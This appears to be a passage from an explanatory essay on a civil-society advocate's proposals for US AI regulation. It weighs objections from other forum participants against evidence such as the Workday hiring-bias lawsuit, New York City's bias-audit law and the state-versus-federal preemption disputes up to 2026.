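Data minimization can conflict with Givens's request on discrimination. Comparing a tool's results by race requires knowing the applicants' race, which is sensitive information the tool itself doesn't need. A workable law would have to let companies collect such data for testing while preventing other uses.

The roadmap came closer to CDT's position on privacy than on any other subject. The AI Working Group supported a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and listed data minimization first among the subjects the law should address. The list also included data security and data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information. But it kept consent and left out civil rights and algorithmic transparency, two of the principles Givens had named.

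Congress had a suitable bill at the time, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024. Cantwell was promoting it with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The first draft included civil-rights protections, but a new House draft dropped them in June. Civil-rights groups turned against the bill, and the committee cancelled its vote. The United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law in December 2026.

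### Particular high-risk uses and frontier models

Givens also asked committees to write laws for particular uses of AI, because some dangers need more than general rules. Her three examples were the biosecurity and national-security risks of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), fraud and extortion with faked audio and video, and AI in finance, which she praised the Banking Committee for examining. Each committee would check how well existing law worked, update it where necessary, and make sure regulators had the money and direction to enforce it.

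This approach suited the hosts, who already wanted committees to do the drafting. The AI Working Group backed a proposal to look for gaps in financial regulation and encouraged legislation to ensure that financial firms used accurate and representative data. For the most capable models, it suggested rules based on what a system can do rather than its size or the computing power used to build it. It did not say which capabilities should trigger a legal requirement. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to test frontier models before release.

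Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish or threaten to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It covers some of the extortion that worried Givens, but not scams that imitate a relative's voice to ask for money.

### The government's own use of AI

Givens's fourth request concerned AI systems that federal agencies use or buy. She wrote that the best way for the United States to distinguish itself from China was to show how a democracy can use AI while respecting people's rights. Congress had already directed the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue binding guidance to agencies. Givens asked Congress to add money, clear standards and public accountability. The Center for Democracy & Technology had told President Biden that summer that agencies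 should not use an AI system unless someone had shown it to be effective, safe and nondiscriminatory.

This request made the most progress, though mostly through the White House. In March 2024, OMB told agencies to test and monitor any AI that affected people's rights or safety, to look for discrimination and reduce it, and to stop using systems that did not comply with its rules.

The Trump administration replaced these rules in April 2025. Agencies must still test what OMB now calls "high-impact" AI, assess its effects and give people a way to appeal, but the new rules omit the specific duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination. OMB could make that change without a vote in Congress, which is a good argument for putting lasting standards into law, as Givens wanted. The Senate hosts also wanted testing, but they would have combined it with faster purchasing of the systems that passed.

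### Research on measuring harm

Finally, Givens asked Congress to fund research on how to test AI systems, measure and reduce bias, and explain what a system does. Her other requests depend on this research, because a legally required bias test is of little use if nobody knows how to do it well.

Even the simple ratio in the hiring example requires information that companies may lack, such as which group each applicant belongs to. In May 2024, CDT's AI Governance Lab published a 120-page report on measuring demographic characteristics to find bias. Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT AI Governance Lab Tackles Measuring AI Bias* (2024) presented the report as a response to governments' growing expectations of companies.

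The AI Working Group recommended funding NIST's testing facilities and research on "trustworthy AI topics". Its examples were transparency, explainability, privacy, interoperability and security, but not bias. Venkatasubramanian told Miller and Hendrix that many participants had stressed the need for broad research on AI and society, but that the hosts had chosen "extremely narrow technical investigations" instead.

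## Objections to her proposals and the evidence on them

Several participants in the Senate forums disagreed with Givens about what Congress should do. Most were stating their own positions rather than answering her, so their objections apply more directly to some of her requests than to others.

### Whether rules slow useful innovation

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the case against Givens's position in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), eight days before the two sat in the same forum. He argued that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because population and natural resources have limits. He also argued that AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, so slowing it down would cause deaths it could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". He thought the public had the most to lose, because inventors keep only about 2% of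 the value they create, a figure he took from the economist William Nordhaus.

His list of harmful ideas included "tech ethics" and "risk management". Givens went on to ask Congress to write AI risk management into law.

Givens and Andreessen disagreed most about what buyers can find out for themselves. Andreessen trusted markets to discipline sellers, who must improve or leave when they lose customers. But this only works if customers can recognise a bad product, and the business owner in Givens's hiring example can't. Andreessen also borrowed the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that knowledge is scattered among the people closest to a transaction and no central planner can collect it. That is a good reason not to let a regulator dictate how a hiring tool should work, but it is a weak objection to disclosure, which gives the buyer information that only the seller had.

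Givens replied to this kind of criticism that basic standards would not curb innovation, but she gave no historical examples. Alondra Nelson gave some at the same forum. In her *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (2023), she credited the Clean Air Act with spreading the catalytic converter and federal aviation rules with making aircraft quieter. Those rules targeted things engineers could measure, such as exhaust fumes and noise. Fairness in hiring is harder to measure, so her examples are encouraging but not closely comparable.

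Andreessen blamed excessive caution for holding back nuclear power, while Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, blamed too little oversight. He argued that better auditing and training could probably have prevented the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, after which the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years. He added that the manufacturer's engineers had spotted the design problem beforehand and failed to tell customers. Givens worried that buyers of AI systems would likewise not be told about defects the seller knew of.

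Givens expected rules to encourage adoption, but the little direct evidence from hiring does not favour her view. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, describes one company that stopped using such tools for jobs in the city in order to comply, though it used them elsewhere. One company proves little, and the city's law did not give buyers the assurance Givens had in mind, because a tool could fail its audit badly and stay in use. Still, some businesses will respond to a new duty by avoiding the technology. Nobody measured whether the tool was better than the people who replaced it, so it is unclear whether dropping it was a loss.

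### Whether existing law is enough

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute spoke at the fifth forum, on elections. In *Statement of Jennifer Huddleston*, Huddleston (2023) asked lawmakers to consider where the harm occurs and whether the law already deals with it before they write new rules. She said the harm often lies in what a person does with the technology. She also warned that broad definitions could cover harmless uses. For example, a rule requiring warning labels on all AI-made election material might apply to a spell-checked script, and people would soon ignore the labels.

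Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee gave the same forum an example that partly supports her. In 2020, two activists made 85,000 robocalls, mostly to Black Americans, falsely warning that voting by mail would expose them to the police and debt collectors. A civic group sued and won under the Voting Rights Act of 1965. But Hewitt told Miller that with AI the callers could have chosen their targets more precisely and imitated his voice, and he did not think existing law was enough for that. A lawsuit also comes too late for anyone the calls have already discouraged from voting.

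Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, made a narrower argument at the sixth forum. Castro (2023) wrote that AI worsens some old privacy problems without creating fundamentally new ones. He expected many fears about AI to fade, as fears about earlier technologies had. He therefore opposed a privacy law specific to AI and wanted a general federal one, which was also Givens's first choice. He accepted that the law on faked intimate images had gaps and asked Congress and the states to fill them. He did not argue that discrimination law was sufficient.

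Castro's main dispute with Givens was over who should be responsible for the harm an AI system causes. He wanted legal liability to fall mainly on whoever uses the system, because the developer of a general language model cannot foresee everything that customers will do with it. Givens wanted developers to have duties as well. Castro's reasoning is sound for a chatbot model with thousands of applications, but weak for a hiring tool, whose developer knows what it is for. Samir Jain of CDT told Miller that most people at the forum agreed on a more flexible principle, that whoever is best placed to prevent a harm should be liable for it.

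#### The Workday case

A lawsuit in California tests how far existing law reaches. Workday sells software that many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He said employers using its software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs, in one case less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

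Mobley sued Workday, the developer, and not the employers, so the court first had to decide whether job-discrimination law covered Workday. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. In July she let a revised complaint continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had handed it their traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claim but kept the disparate impact claim.

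In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. That July she extended the claim to people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

The case supports Huddleston's argument because a court applied old statutes to a new kind of company without Congress having to act. In a simpler case in 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle federal charges over software that automatically rejected older applicants.

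But as Jain had warned companies would, Workday argued that the law did not cover it, and Mobley needed 17 months to get past that argument. Other trial judges do not have to follow Lin's reasoning. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age-discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Because the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability, applicants increasingly have to bring these cases themselves, usually without knowing how the software assessed them. Existing law covers some of the harm Givens described but does little to help applicants discover it.

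### Whether the gravest risks lie elsewhere

Max Tegmark agreed with Givens that regulation helps innovation, but his priorities were different. He divided AI into narrow systems built for one task, general-purpose systems that people can control, and "uncontrollable" systems far more capable than humans. He thought that leading companies were racing to build the uncontrollable kind and that it could "even wipe out humanity".

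He asked Congress to require independent audits and a licence before anyone deployed a highly capable general-purpose system, or a narrow one in a high-risk setting such as critical infrastructure. The developer would have to prove the system suitable. Congress would refuse licences to develop uncontrollable AI, at least until adequate safeguards existed. Companies would register large purchases of computing power and large training runs, and a new federal authority would supervise general-purpose AI.

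Givens named the biosecurity and national-security risks of frontier models in her third request, and the impact assessments she proposed would have applied to the developers of those models too. But she mentioned those risks as one example of work for individual committees, after the general protections she wanted for all AI. She did not ask for licensing or a new agency.

Tegmark and Givens also differed over ordinary hiring software, the subject she used as her main example. Tegmark wrote that existing rules for narrow AI in fields including employment might be sufficient in many cases or need only minor changes, which was closer to Huddleston's position than to hers.

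Assessing a system repeatedly during use, as Givens wanted, is a reasonable safeguard for a hiring tool. If an assessment finds bias late, the employer can still withdraw the tool and a court can compensate the applicants. Repeated assessment offers much less protection against a published model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Tegmark pointed out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can reliably take them back. For the most capable models, the case for approval before release is therefore stronger than Givens's statement suggests.

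That does not make her other requests a distraction. Okezue Bell, president of the advocacy group Fidutam, told Miller that several people at the eighth forum thought dealing with near-term harms would help prevent long-term ones. This is plausible where both kinds of work need the same things, such as skilled auditors and regulators with access to companies' records. But a test for unequal pass rates does not measure the risk from biological weapons, so Congress would have to pay for both.

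The two camps agree more on enforcement. In June 2026 the president of Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, welcomed a White House order on AI but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". Givens had warned against self-certification out of the same distrust of voluntary promises.

### Whether audits protect anyone

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, a law on automated hiring tools, in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for unequal results by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, so it is the best available test of what Givens proposed.

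For *Null Compliance*, researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job-seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers in writing for corrections.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
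|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have sent notices only to people who applied. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

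The larger difficulty is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Two companies can use identical software, and only the one that gives the score more weight than any other factor needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study's title refers to the problem that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or hiding something.

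The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 ratios comparing groups' results fell below the four-fifths guideline of 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers had a reason to withhold bad results, which could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that might cost far more than the city's fine.

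More audits appeared later, but not many. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public report up to early November 2024 and found 44. In September 2024 the city said it had received no complaints related to the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

A state audit soon gave reason to distrust that silence. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department in charge. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The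 department agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

Most of this evidence counts against weak duties rather than against audits. New York required an outside auditor, so it avoided the self-certification that Givens warned about. But it let employers certify that they needed no audit, which had much the same effect. It also set no minimum audit result and put no duty on the developers who hold most of the data. Givens's proposal would have covered developers, but it did not say who decides whether a system is covered or what happens when a system does badly.

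*Null Compliance* suggests that lawmakers could close those gaps by covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight employers say they give it. Lawmakers could also collect the reports in one public place and set a minimum acceptable ratio, even an imperfect one. The paper also recommends that employers report on the human alternative to the tool, since an applicant who avoids a biased tool may face a more biased recruiter.

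Better drafting would not fix some of the problems. The audits left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omitted results concerned Indigenous people. New York's audits also did not cover age or disability, two of the grounds on which Mobley sued. An audit is useful evidence about the groups it covers, but Congress would still need a ban on discrimination to protect everyone else.

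Illinois has taken that route with amendments to its Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026. They prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The ban applies even if an employer declines to publish a report.

### Federal law against state law

While Congress debated, states and cities wrote their own rules, which raised the question of whether a federal law should replace them. Givens had not addressed this in 2023. She asked for "baseline" protections, which suggests a minimum that states could exceed, but she did not say so. Castro explicitly said that a federal privacy law should override state laws. He cited data breach reporting, where all 50 states have their own requirements on how quickly to report and to whom.

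In May 2024, Colorado passed the state law closest to Givens's requests. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Deployers would have to carry out impact assessments, tell people when they used AI and offer a way to appeal. The law also covered unintended discrimination, while Givens had left unclear whether her proposals did. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations about its effect on the technology industry. In August 2025, after months of argument over the burden on businesses, Colorado postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026.

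In Washington, Republicans tried to stop such laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. CDT opposed the moratorium, which offered no federal protections to replace the state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Supporters of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, then failed to get it into the annual defence bill.

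In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's law for criticism. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed judges or Congress to agree. The 2026 bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan brought the question back to Congress.

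Castro's complaint about conflicting rules has some merit, especially for small companies that sell in every state. But the evidence so far favours letting states continue to make their own rules until Congress has a law to replace them. New York City's mistakes are known because it tried an audit law, and Illinois is now testing a different approach. A national law modelled on New York's would have repeated those mistakes everywhere, and if it had preempted state laws, no state could have corrected them.

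### After the November 2026 elections

Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress takes office in January 2027, so the sponsors of the AI Civil Rights Act and the Algorithmic Accountability Act will have to introduce them again.

Any federal AI law will also need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds majorities in both houses to override his veto. Trump has wanted to curb state AI laws, so supporters of federal protections may have to decide how much state authority to give up in exchange.
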